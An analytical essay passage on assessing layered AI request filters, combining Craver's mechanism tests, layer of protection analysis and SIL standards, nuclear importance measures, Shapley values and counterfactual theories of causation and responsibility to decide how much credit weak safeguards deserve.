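Something counts as a component only if it passes both experiments, because either one alone could mislead. Cutting the electricity to a server stops its filters from working, but the power supply does much the same thing whether requests are harmful or harmless, so it is a background condition rather than one of the parts that pick out harmful requests. A counter that records every blocked request changes whenever the system blocks something, but tampering with it would not affect which requests get through.

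Critics have questioned the half of the test that starts from the whole. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that what a whole mechanism does is made up of what its parts do, so nobody can intervene on the whole without also intervening on the parts. A later account by Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich avoids much of this difficulty by describing the whole as a connection between inputs and outputs, and its components as the causes in between. An experimenter can then change the input and observe what happens to the components.

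Craver's test needs a small change to apply to intermittent safeguards, because removing C makes no difference to most requests. What changes is the probability. C is a component of the mechanism that stops harmful requests if it is in the system and meets two further conditions:

- changing C, while leaving the other safeguards as they are, can change the probability that the system stops a harmful request; and
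- replacing a harmless request with a harmful one can change the probability that C blocks it, if it reaches C.

C passes the test easily. Removing it lowers the system's probability of stopping a harmful request from 0.96 to 0.92. In the other direction, if C wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, changing a request from harmless to harmful raises the probability that C blocks it from 0.01 to 0.5. Neither result depends on C catching more harmful requests than it misses.

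The lucky charm meets neither condition. The coin that blocks requests on heads meets only the first, because it is equally likely to block harmful and harmless requests. The test therefore distinguishes a weak detector from random blocking.

There is no minimum success rate here, just as there was none in Cummins's theory. A filter that stops 1 percent of the harmful requests that reach it and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones is a component, though a nearly useless one. This seems right, because whether something is part of a mechanism is a yes-or-no question, separate from whether it adds enough to justify its drawbacks.

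Probabilities make the experiments harder to interpret. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests through the system with C and another 100 through the system without it. On average, four will get through with C and eight without it, but there is about a one-in-seven chance that the system will do at least as well without C. With 1,000 requests in each test, that chance falls to well under one in a thousand. A small test that shows no difference is therefore poor evidence that C does nothing.

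### When a back-up hides the effect

Even a perfect experiment can give the wrong result if another part takes over. Suppose C has a fixed gap and the company adds D, an exact copy of C, so both always miss the same requests. Four harmful requests in a hundred still get through. If someone removes only C or only D, the remaining filter catches everything the other would have caught, and the number stays at four. Judging by these two experiments alone, neither filter does anything, but if someone removes both, eight requests get through.

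The hiding is complete only because C and D overlap completely. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping any given request that reached it, two in a hundred requests would get through with both in place, and four would get through with either one removed.

Back-ups also hide part of A's effect, even though no other safeguard is a copy of it. A stops 80 requests in a hundred, but B and C would have caught 64 of those, so removing A lets through only 16 more. Anyone who predicted the damage from removing A by counting the requests it blocks would overestimate it fivefold, and measuring only the effect of removal leaves out most of the requests A normally stops. Which number is more useful depends on what one wants to measure, but either is enough to show that A is a component.

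The neuromuscular junction is a more extreme case. Disabling any one of the mouse's 1,400 vesicles would almost never stop the muscle from contracting, so someone who tested each vesicle in turn could wrongly conclude that none of them helps the muscle contract. In principle, measuring the average amount of neurotransmitter released solves this problem, because losing one vesicle lowers it slightly. For safeguards, a similarly fine measure might be how many requests reach the last filter, as well as whether any harm occurred that month.

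This does not help with C and its copy, D, since removing either one alone leaves even the probability of harm unchanged. The solution is to switch off one before testing the other. With D off, removing C raises the number of requests that get through from four to eight, and the same is true of removing D with C off. The restated test should therefore allow an experimenter to switch off other safeguards before changing the one in question.

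The test for being a component should not allow every kind of preparation, or nearly anything could pass. Even an uninstalled spare filter would make a difference if someone first connected it. A reasonable limit is that the experimenter may switch off things already in place but may not repair or add anything. Under this rule, a back-up that starts automatically when another component fails is part of the system, even if that other component has never failed. A smoke detector with a dead battery is not, because it would make no difference until somebody replaced the battery.

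One can also watch what happens to individual requests without removing anything. If C comes before D and blocks a request, C causes that request to fail, and the request never reaches D. This shows that C is working but not whether D works, since D will appear idle as long as C is there.

A company that tests its safeguards by switching them off one at a time could therefore remove too many of them. It would correctly find that the system does as well without C, and as well without D, so removing either filter alone would do no harm. But if it removed both, the number of harmful requests getting through would double. To avoid this, the company would have to retest the second filter after removing the first.

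## When safety engineers credit a safeguard

C passes the test for being a component, yet many safety engineers would leave it out of their calculations. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 book, to decide which safeguards to count. According to the center's parent organization, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), LOPA uses conservative rules to combine estimates of how often something goes wrong, how likely the safeguards are to fail and how bad the result would be.

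### One accident at a time

A LOPA deals with one scenario, meaning a single cause that leads to a single consequence. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, lists the safeguards that might stop it from doing harm, and keeps only those that qualify as independent protection layers (IPLs). The rest is multiplication:

Frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × miss probability of each IPL

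If the result is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

Suppose a pipeline fills a petrol tank, and the equipment that controls the level fails once in ten years. Petrol will then pour over the top unless something stops the flow. The analyst finds four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Miss probability | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who answers a separate high-level alarm | 0.1 | Yes |
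| Separate automatic shut-off valve | 0.01 | Yes |
| Wall around the tank (a dike) | 0.01 for a small leak | No, because it would fill up and overflow too |
| Night guard who might notice the spill | 0.5 | No |

HSE, the UK Health and Safety Executive, describes the operator's figure as typical for a well-designed system. With the two layers that qualify, the frequency of a serious spill is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001 a year (once in 10,000 years). If the target is once in 100,000 years, the plant falls short by a factor of ten. If the analyst had also credited the dike with 0.01, the plant would have appeared to beat the target by a factor of ten.

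Leaving the guard out of the calculation means assuming a miss probability of 1, which is implausible. A guard who notices half of all spills would halve the frequency of serious ones.

### What a layer has to show

Primatech's consultancy note *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives three minimum criteria for crediting a safeguard as a protection layer. It must be effective, meaning it would prevent the harm if it worked as designed. It must be independent of the cause and of every other layer the analyst has credited. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check that it works and achieves the claimed miss probability.

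The Center for Chemical Process Safety has a longer list, which also requires that the layer be dependable, that people be unable to alter it without authorization, and that someone review changes before they are made. An AI filter whose threshold any engineer can adjust would do badly on the last two requirements.

Some analysts also require specificity, meaning that someone designed the layer as a safeguard. A company's limit on requests per user would fail this test if the company set it only to save money, no matter how much it slowed attackers down. Whether a safeguard gets credit can therefore depend on its history, which Cummins's theory leaves out.

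Much of the difficulty is deciding what belongs to a layer. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, says an active layer must "Detect, Decide, Deflect". Safety reviews used to list safeguards by the code name of an alarm, but an alarm only detects. The full layer also includes the operator who decides what to do, everyone who covers that operator's holidays, and the valve they must close by hand. Dowell suggests checking whether the valve still has a handle and whether a tree branch has grown through its wheel.

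### The same safeguard in another scenario

A safeguard can qualify in one scenario but not in another. If a pipeline keeps pumping, the dike in the example is useless as a layer unless someone detects the spill and stops the flow. But if someone leaves a drain valve open while nothing is flowing into the tank, a dike built to hold 110 percent of the tank's contents can contain the whole leak. This also depends on the liquid, since Dowell knows of a corrosive spill that ate into a dike wall and leaked out.

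The cause of a problem can also disqualify a layer. If an operator's mistake causes the problem, Primatech does not allow credit for the same operator fixing it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite tests in which cars' automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Similarly, an AI filter that reads only typed text might earn credit against typed requests but none against requests hidden in images. So a statement that C is or is not an IPL is incomplete unless it specifies the scenario.

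### One demand in ten

Many practitioners also require a layer to fail on no more than one demand in ten, which means it must cut the frequency of harm at least tenfold. The rule suits the method's low precision. AIChE describes analysts estimating the effectiveness of layers to the nearest order of magnitude, so the smallest possible credit is a factor of ten. A layer that fails on 20 percent of demands cuts the frequency of harm only fivefold, which a cautious analyst rounds down to no credit.

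One in ten also marks the bottom of the scale in IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Miss probability | Reduction in the frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
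| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |

To qualify for a level, a safeguard must have a low miss probability, and engineers must follow design and testing methods that become stricter as the level rises. The methods are required because the probability calculation covers random hardware failures and largely leaves out design mistakes.

Below SIL 1, the lowest level, are ordinary alarms, controls and human routines, which may do a lot of good but are not built to the standard. IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for its ordinary control system. In slides on the standard, Chambers (2016) gives the limit as less than tenfold, while the consultancy Kenexis gives a maximum of tenfold.

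The practitioners' rule treats one in ten as the minimum a layer must achieve, while IEC 61511 treats it as the maximum anyone can claim for ordinary equipment. If both rules apply and the limit really is "less than ten", an ordinary control system can never qualify as a layer.

### Fifteen studies of fuel tanks

The minimum is also less strict in practice than it sounds. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites later sent LOPA studies to HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) presented data from 15 of them and reviewed seven in detail.

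Eleven of the 15 studies credited at least one layer with a miss probability above 0.1. Nine used 0.19, the miss probability of a layer that needs both a gauge and an operator to work, when each fails one time in ten. The reviewers criticised many of the figures for lack of evidence and many of the layers for sharing equipment, but they did not object that any layer was too weak to count.

A company the reviewers call Company G relied on three layers much like A, B and C. It gave its manual emergency shutdown a miss probability of 0.4, its tank alarms 0.3 and its automatic valve trip 0.42, which multiply to about 0.05. The reviewers thought 0.42 was plausible, and 0.3 was reasonable if the operator had nothing else to do. They found no data to support the 0.4 for manual shutdown, and could not tell whether it covered the equipment, the operator or both. They also noticed that the company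 had counted failure of the tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then credited alarms that depended on the same gauge. They concluded that the layers seemed to share too many components to be effective.

The decision to credit these layers made a large difference. On the company's own figures, the accident would happen 0.038 times a year without them and 0.0019 times a year with them, against a target of one in a million. To close the gap, a new safeguard would need a miss probability of about 0.0005, which is in the range of SIL 3. Without any credit for the three weak layers, it would need about 0.00003, which is SIL 4. (The company eventually chose SIL 2, and the reviewers thought this reasonable because the data were so uncertain and some values looked too pessimistic.)

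### Treating A, B and C as one layer

Safeguards A, B and C all fail the one-in-ten rule, so an assessor who applied it strictly would expect every harmful request to get through. But if their misses are independent, the three together miss only 4 percent of harmful requests, which would be well within the limit for a single layer.

If nobody knows how the misses overlap, B and C might miss everything that A misses. The only safe figure for the combination is then A's own miss probability of 0.2, so the combination falls short as well.

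Engineers often build a single protective function with two sensors, either of which can trigger it, and calculate one miss probability for the pair, allowing for causes that could disable both. An assessor could apply the same arithmetic to three filters grouped as one function.

Testing the whole series would give the best evidence, because it directly measures how often all three miss the same request. If four out of 100 test requests got through, the assessor could be fairly confident that the combined layer qualified, because a layer that really missed 10 percent would let through four or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. The assessor should still not claim the full 25-fold reduction. The test shows with 95 percent confidence only that the miss probability is below about 0.09, which is an elevenfold reduction.

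The requests in such a test must resemble those the system will face, and 100 rewordings of one request do not count as 100 tests. The boundary must include anything that all three filters rely on, such as the server that passes requests to them. If the company updates B, it has to repeat the test for the whole series. If the assessor credits the series as one layer, they cannot also count A as a separate layer.

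Morikawa and Matsubara similarly suggest that a simultaneous error by three or more components that learn from data might count as a "safe fault", a category in the car industry's standard for combinations of failures that need no further protection. The components would have to work independently, with different designs or different inputs, and separate teams would train them on separate data. But even in combination, each component might have to meet the integrity level the designers had set for the whole.

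The SIL table also makes a combined miss probability of 0.04 look better than it should, because the table covers functions that act at most once a year, while a popular AI system may receive harmful requests all day. For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 begins at one failure in 100,000 hours. If one harmful request arrives every hour, a series that misses 4 percent of them fails every 25 hours on average, which is 4,000 times too often for SIL 1. The filters may still be acceptable, since one bad answer from a chatbot is usually much less serious than a petrol explosion, but "better than one in ten" can mean very different amounts of harm.

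### Whether the threshold is too strict

The threshold stops companies from claiming high reliability by listing many weak safeguards, because none of those safeguards earns credit. Without it, ten safeguards that each miss half of their demands would, on paper, miss only about one in a thousand between them, which would look like SIL 3. Most companies could think of ten such safeguards.

Every credited layer also needs testing, records and trained staff, and a company may do better to put that effort into one strong layer. After Buncefield, most of the consultants who wrote the LOPA studies recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. Chambers and colleagues approved of this because they had found so many problems in the data.

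Yet a single weak layer cannot mislead an assessor very much. If C was credited with a miss probability of 0.5 but turns out to do nothing, the assessor has underestimated the harm by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 100 for a useless relief valve credited with 0.01. An assessor worried about optimism should therefore look hardest at claims of large risk reduction, which meet the threshold.

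Under the rule, a layer that fails on 10 percent of demands reduces the calculated harm tenfold, but one that fails on 11 percent doesn't reduce it. This gives analysts a reason to choose a failure probability of 0.1. Chambers and colleagues found that the studies usually gave this value to tank gauges and to operators answering alarms, and that the analysts had taken it from the standard without evidence of their own.

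The threshold seems sensible for quick analyses that take their figures from tables, since the errors in those figures can easily exceed the benefit of a weak layer. It is harder to defend when someone has measured the layer under realistic conditions. It would then be better to credit what the measurements support, with a margin for statistical uncertainty, than to give no credit for a well-supported fivefold reduction.

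### Credit is a matter of evidence

Safety engineers can refuse to credit a safeguard without concluding that it does not work, much as a court can exclude a confession because of how the police obtained it without finding that the confession is false.

The limit on ordinary control systems is the clearest example. Chambers and colleagues explain that a company cannot claim a miss probability below 0.1 for such a system, even if a detailed analysis supports one. The rule limits what a company can claim for equipment that nobody built and checked to the standard, however sound the analysis is.

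The rules on dependent layers are similar. If one cause could disable two safeguards, Primatech allows credit for only one and suggests, to be cautious, choosing the one with the higher miss probability. The calculation leaves out the other safeguard, even though it may well stop some accidents that the first would miss.

Company G had also divided its estimate of harm by five for staff training and by two for fire alarms and emergency procedures. The reviewers said neither claim was appropriate in a LOPA. Training presumably helps operators respond to alarms, so giving it separate credit may count the same benefit twice.

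Credit can also exceed the actual protection. Dowell reports that very few existing SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions can be expected to give more than SIL 1 protection, because people make errors that the calculations leave out, such as forgetting to switch a function back on after maintenance. Analysts commonly give a pressure relief valve a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. But if workers leave the pipe to it closed 2 percent of the time, the chance is about 3 percent.

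Suppose the company running A, B and C loses all its test records for C. A careful assessor would immediately withdraw credit for C, even though C would still stop as many requests as before.

### Guarding AI with simpler systems

AI companies often call their filters and monitors "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. Researchers at the university later proposed a pattern for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded, and that covers the whole system. A filter's score on a set of test requests would be only a small part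 of such a case.

Engineers who build critical systems traditionally need a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they propose relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards", ideally conventional ones that engineers can understand and verify. In the purest version of their approach, the assessor gives no "credit" for the AI's own good behaviour.

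This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI if it strays. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the same arrangement in terms of integrity levels. An independent monitor takes on the level that the learned component would have needed, so engineers can treat that component as unrelated to safety. The AI pilot would then get no credit for reliability, even if it strayed only once in a thousand flights.

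Language is much harder to guard. A program can check a drone's position without AI, but to judge whether a request is harmful, it generally has to understand the request. It may also need context. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a person who asks an AI system to rewrite some text may be improving their own English or disguising plagiarism, and a guard may be unable to distinguish the two. Conventional software can check the answer in some cases, such as when an AI system writes a plan or code. But A, B and C are probably AI systems, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms they would be unassured guards.

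Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that combining several unassured guards produces an assured one. They call it naive to multiply two miss probabilities of one in 10,000 and claim a combined probability of one in 100 million, because nobody can feasibly demonstrate that the failures are independent. Testing the combination does not help when failures must be this rare. Aircraft makers need critical failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, and a billion-hour test would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running continuously.

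The one-in-ten threshold is far easier to test. If a series of filters stops all 29 of 29 representative harmful requests, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing could contribute adequate assurance for AI applications that need only modest confidence. Their objection to multiplying is therefore a better reason to measure A, B and C together than to deny them any credit.

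They go further on general-purpose AI, concluding that general constraints built into guards can provide neither automated protection nor assurance. Their argument supports the claim about assurance, since nobody can predict when a guard will misread the context. But it does not show that guards provide no protection, because a guard that often misreads the context may still stop half the harmful requests that reach it.

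Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby explain how a safeguard can be useful without strong assurance. Nuclear plants usually have a control system, a limitation system that intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown system. Engineers design the first two carefully, but the safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system is still useful because it almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

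A, B and C could do the same job in front of a strong backup, if one existed. Suppose the backup misses one harmful request in 100 and stops the others by shutting down the service. On its own, it would cause 99 shutdowns for every 100 harmful requests, but behind A, B and C it would cause at most four. The assessor could credit the backup alone and promise that, on average, no more than one harmful request in 100 would get through. That promise would hold however much the safeguards' misses overlapped, because a request has to get past the backup to do harm.

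## Measuring how much one safeguard contributes

Suppose the company that runs A, B and C has to save money, and somebody proposes dropping C. That looks like the obvious choice because, according to the logs, C stops only four of every hundred harmful requests, while A stops 80.

The figure of four understates how effective C is, because C comes last and stops half of the requests that reach it. If A failed, C would stop 20 requests in a hundred, and if B failed too, C would stop 50.

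Nuclear engineers have several "importance measures" for how much one part contributes to the safety of a whole plant. These measures can rank the same safeguards differently, so the company should choose one based on the decision it is trying to make.

### Comparing the system with and without a safeguard

Most of these measures use three probabilities. For A, B and C, they are:

- H, the probability that a harmful request gets through now, which is 0.04;
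- H(fails), the probability if the safeguard in question missed everything, which is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.08 for C; and
- H(perfect), the probability if that safeguard missed nothing, which is 0 in each case, because one perfect safeguard would stop every request.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give formulas that come to the following when the misses are independent:

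| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | H(fails) ÷ H | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Birnbaum importance | H(fails) − H(perfect) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Improvement potential | H − H(perfect) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Risk reduction worth | H ÷ H(perfect) | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

Risk achievement worth is how many times greater the harm would be without the safeguard. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended it for deciding which parts of a nuclear plant most need maintenance. If safeguards A and C both stop working and only one engineer is on call, the engineer should fix A first, because that would cut harm to a fifth, while fixing C would only halve it.

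A ratio is less useful for deciding whether to remove a safeguard, because doubling a tiny risk may be acceptable. Suppose A, B and C are followed by a backup that misses one request in 100, and its misses are independent of theirs. Removing C then raises the number of requests that get through from four in 10,000 to eight. C's risk achievement worth is still 2, but the company might reasonably remove C to spare its users the false alarms.

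That decision depends on the difference, H(fails) − H, which is 0.04 for C without the backup and 0.0004 with it. The company can multiply the difference by the number of harmful requests it expects and by the harm each would do, then compare the result with what C costs. NRC records a similar proposal by Dr Garrick, who argued that analysts could calculate a nuclear waste repository's performance with and without a particular barrier.

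### Which safeguard to improve

In 1969, the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring how much H changes when one safeguard's miss probability changes slightly and the others stay the same. Reducing A's miss probability by 0.1 cuts the harmful requests that get through from four in a hundred to two. Reducing B's by the same amount leaves three, and reducing C's leaves 3.2.

A is the safeguard to improve, even though it is already the best, because B and C together are a weaker backup for A than A and B are for C. B and C would let through 20 percent of the extra requests that an improved A catches, while A and B would let through only 8 percent of the extra requests that an improved C catches.

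But the same reduction in miss probability is harder to achieve for some safeguards than for others. A would have to catch half of the requests it misses now, and C only a fifth. If the same amount of work would halve the misses of any of the three, two requests in a hundred would get through whichever one the company chose. If the company can replace one safeguard with a new one that misses 1 percent, it should replace C. That would cut harm 50-fold, compared with 40-fold for B and 20-fold for A.

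The company could therefore reasonably improve A, replace C, or choose whichever is cheapest. Birnbaum's measure supports improving A only when the improvements being compared are small and cost the same per 0.01 reduction in miss probability.

Birnbaum importance also helps decide what to test. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, then looking for better data on the parts with the highest importance. An error of 0.1 in the estimate for A changes the estimated share of requests that get through by 2 in 100, while the same error for C changes it by only 0.8 in 100.

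Birnbaum importance does not depend on the safeguard's own miss probability, which Haugen and Rausand note may be a weakness. If C improved until it missed only one request in a thousand, its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.08. The measure shows how much the system depends on whatever safeguard is in C's position, so it is a poor way to credit C for its performance.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, split Birnbaum importance into two differences. The first is how much the system's reliability would fall if a safeguard were disabled, which is 0.16 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.04 for C. The second is how much it would rise if the safeguard were made perfect, which is 0.04 for all three. So a saboteur who could disable only one safeguard would do the most damage by choosing A, but a defender who could make only one perfect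 would gain the same from any of the three.

Vesely and colleagues recommended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. It has no finite value here because making any one safeguard perfect would eliminate all the harm, leaving zero in the denominator. The comparison with a replacement that misses 1 percent is a more realistic version of this measure, and it ranks the three safeguards.

### A standard measure that cannot rank them

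Fussell–Vesely importance is among the most common measures of a safeguard's contribution in the nuclear industry. It uses minimal cut sets, which are groups of failures that together cause harm but would not if any one of them were removed. A safeguard's Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability, given that harm has occurred, that at least one minimal cut set containing the safeguard's failure has occurred.

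Harm follows only if A, B and C all miss, so the only minimal cut set contains all three misses. PTC's software documentation page *Fussell-Vesely Importance* makes the same point about any system that fails only when every part does. The Fussell-Vesely importance of each safeguard is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 for each if C missed 99 percent of requests.

Criticality importance, which engineers use to decide what to repair first, has the same problem. It is the probability, given that the system has failed, that a part has failed and that repairing it would restore the system. Whenever a harmful request gets through, all three safeguards have missed it and any one of them could have stopped it, so the value is 1 for all three.

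These measures work better when there are several routes to harm. Suppose that for every 100 typed harmful requests, ten more arrive hidden in images, which only C can read. C stops five of those ten, so nine harmful requests get through, four typed and five in images. C missed all nine, while A and B each missed the four typed ones, so Fussell–Vesely importance is 1 for C and about 0.44 for A and B. The measure correctly ranks C highest, but it does so because C was involved in the most failures, not because C gives the most protection.

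Regulators and plant operators use such values to sort equipment into categories. According to *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some applications put a part in the high category if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth is above 100, or if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2. All three safeguards are in the high category under that rule. If the rule required only a risk achievement worth above 2, C would not qualify, because its value is exactly 2.

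The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary and preferred to calculate how each decision would change the risk, where possible. It also warned that a group of parts may be important even if no single part in it is. For example, if ten independent filters each miss 90 percent of what reaches them, removing any one makes harm only 1.1 times as frequent, but removing all ten makes it almost three times as frequent.

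### Sharing the credit for 96 stopped requests

Suppose the company wants to divide a bonus among the teams that built A, B and C, based on how much each safeguard contributed to stopping 96 of every 100 requests. It could count the stops in the logs, but then C's team would get 12 times as much if C came first in the queue as it would if C came last. It could instead count how many more requests would get through without each safeguard, which is 16 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Those add up to only 26, so no team would get credit for the other 70 stopped requests.

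The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, solves both problems. It imagines installing the safeguards one at a time and records how many extra requests each one stops when it arrives. It then averages over every possible order:

| Order of installation | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 12 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 6 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 32 | 60 | 4 |
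| B, C, A | 16 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 44 | 29 | 23 |

As probabilities, the Shapley values are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.23, which add up to the system's 0.96. In general, with n safeguards:

Shapley value of i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [P(S with i) − P(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other safeguards, including the empty group. P(S) is the probability that the group stops a harmful request, and s is the number of safeguards in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the safeguards in which exactly that group comes before i. For C, the sum is 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.04 = 0.23.

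Shapley derived the formula by listing conditions a fair division should meet, including equal treatment of players in equal positions, and proving that only one formula meets them all. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip noticed that reliability engineers had independently invented closely related measures up to two decades later.

The Shapley value is a good way to divide credit, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to keep C. C's share is 23 requests in a hundred, but removing it would let through only four more. Its share also depends on what else is installed. If the company adds a fourth independent safeguard with a miss probability of 0.5, C's share falls from 23 requests in a hundred to 19, although C works as before.

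Averaging over all orders also treats each order as equally likely, which can be unrealistic. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip discuss a measure by Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan that assigns credit or blame to the part whose failure finally brings the system down. They show that this measure equals the Shapley value if the parts are interchangeable in how they fail and nobody repairs them, but that the two may differ when parts are repaired.

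In one example, a system fails when part 3 is down at the same time as part 1, part 2 or both. The parts break equally often and take equally long to repair. If parts are rarely down, part 3's failure triggers half of all system breakdowns, and parts 1 and 2 each trigger a quarter. If parts are down nearly all the time, part 3 triggers almost every breakdown. The Shapley value gives part 3 a two-thirds share in both cases. A company that wants to know which of its intermittent safeguards usually triggers a breakdown therefore needs to know how long they stay off.

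### Counting halvings

There is a way to divide the credit without averaging. Each safeguard divides harm by its own risk reduction factor, which is 5 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for C, and the factors multiply to 25. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is one halving of harm:

log₂ 5 + log₂ 2.5 + log₂ 2 = 2.32 + 1.32 + 1 = 4.64

A contributes 2.32 halvings, B 1.32 and C 1. If misses are independent, these values are the same in every order of installation, so they don't need to be averaged across orders, and adding a fourth safeguard doesn't change them. A gets 50 percent of the total, B 28 percent and C 22 percent, close to the 46, 30 and 24 percent given by the Shapley values.

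Safety integrity levels are a coarse version of this scale, since each step up adds 1 to the base-10 logarithm. C scores 0.3 on that scale.

This seems the best single description of how good each safeguard is, because C's score isn't lowered by its position behind A and B. But it treats every halving as equal. Cutting the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 50 counts the same as cutting it from eight to four, though the first prevents far more harm. A perfect safeguard also gets an infinite score, so the others have no meaningful share of the total. A company deciding how much to spend on C still needs to know how much more harm would occur without it.

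### Who stopped this request?

All these measures are averages. They do not identify which safeguard was responsible for stopping a particular request, which depends more on what would have happened without each one.

The philosophers Michael McDermott and John Collins discussed a similar case, in which someone catches a ball flying towards a window. A second catcher, standing behind the first, would have caught the ball if the first had not. Did the first catcher save the window?

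Collins, Hall and Paul's *Counterfactuals and Causation* explains a simple theory of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose someone catches a ball heading for a window, and a second catcher standing behind would have caught it otherwise. The theory implies that the first catch did not save the window, since the window would have survived without it. The second catcher did not save it either, since the ball never got that far. On this theory, nobody saved the window, although it would have broken if both catchers had been absent.

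*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) gives another example of a backup. An assassin poisons someone's coffee, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, but we still judge that the first assassin caused the death. If a backup does not excuse the first assassin, it seems unfair for a backup to deprive the first catcher of credit. However, Hitchcock leaves open whether prevention is causation in the full sense, so the two cases may not be exactly alike.

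People's judgements also depend on the backup. In McDermott's version, a solid brick wall stands between the catcher and the window, and many people hesitate to say that the catcher saved the window. McDermott thought the catcher should get the credit anyway, because the ball never reached the wall. Collins suggested that people's judgements depend on how far-fetched it is to imagine the backup failing, since a second catcher could easily drop the ball but a ball would not fly through a brick wall. Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, reports experimental evidence that in some backup cases people's intuitions do not contradict the simple theory.

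Safeguards B and C are much more like clumsy catchers than a wall. They would have caught most of the requests A stops, but each misses so often that both could easily have missed any one of them. On Collins's reasoning, A therefore deserves some credit for every request it stops.

C contributes more per blocked request than A does. Collins and colleagues describe a version of the theory for cases that involve chance, in which a cause typically makes its effect more likely. If the misses are random, a request that A blocks would have had an 80 percent chance of being stopped without A, but a request that C blocks would certainly have got through without C, because C is the last safeguard in the queue.

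If B and C have fixed gaps, the company can run them on the requests that A blocked and determine for each request whether A's block was necessary, instead of relying on probabilities.

### Dividing responsibility for one outcome

The simple theory gives a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility instead:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

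A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

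The responsibilities of the eleven voters add up to almost 2, so this model does not divide a fixed amount of credit. But it seems to fit how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that in experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, the model predicted people's judgements of the responsibility of individuals in a group better than a simple counterfactual model did.

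The degree of responsibility is easiest to apply to A, B and C if they all check every request at the same time. If two of them flag a request, each flag would be decisive only if the other safeguard had missed it, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If all three flag it, each has a responsibility of 1/3.

| Safeguards that flag the request | Harmful requests out of 100 | Responsibility of each |
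|---|---|---|
| All three | 24 | 1/3 |
| Two | 46 | 1/2 |
| One | 26 | 1 |
| None | 4 | None |

If we count a safeguard's responsibility as 0 for each request it doesn't flag, its average responsibility over all 100 requests is 0.44 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.23 for C. These averages equal the Shapley values. The two methods match here because one flag is enough to stop a request, so the responsibilities for each stopped request add up to 1. They give different results for the 11–0 vote, where each voter's Shapley value would be 1/11.

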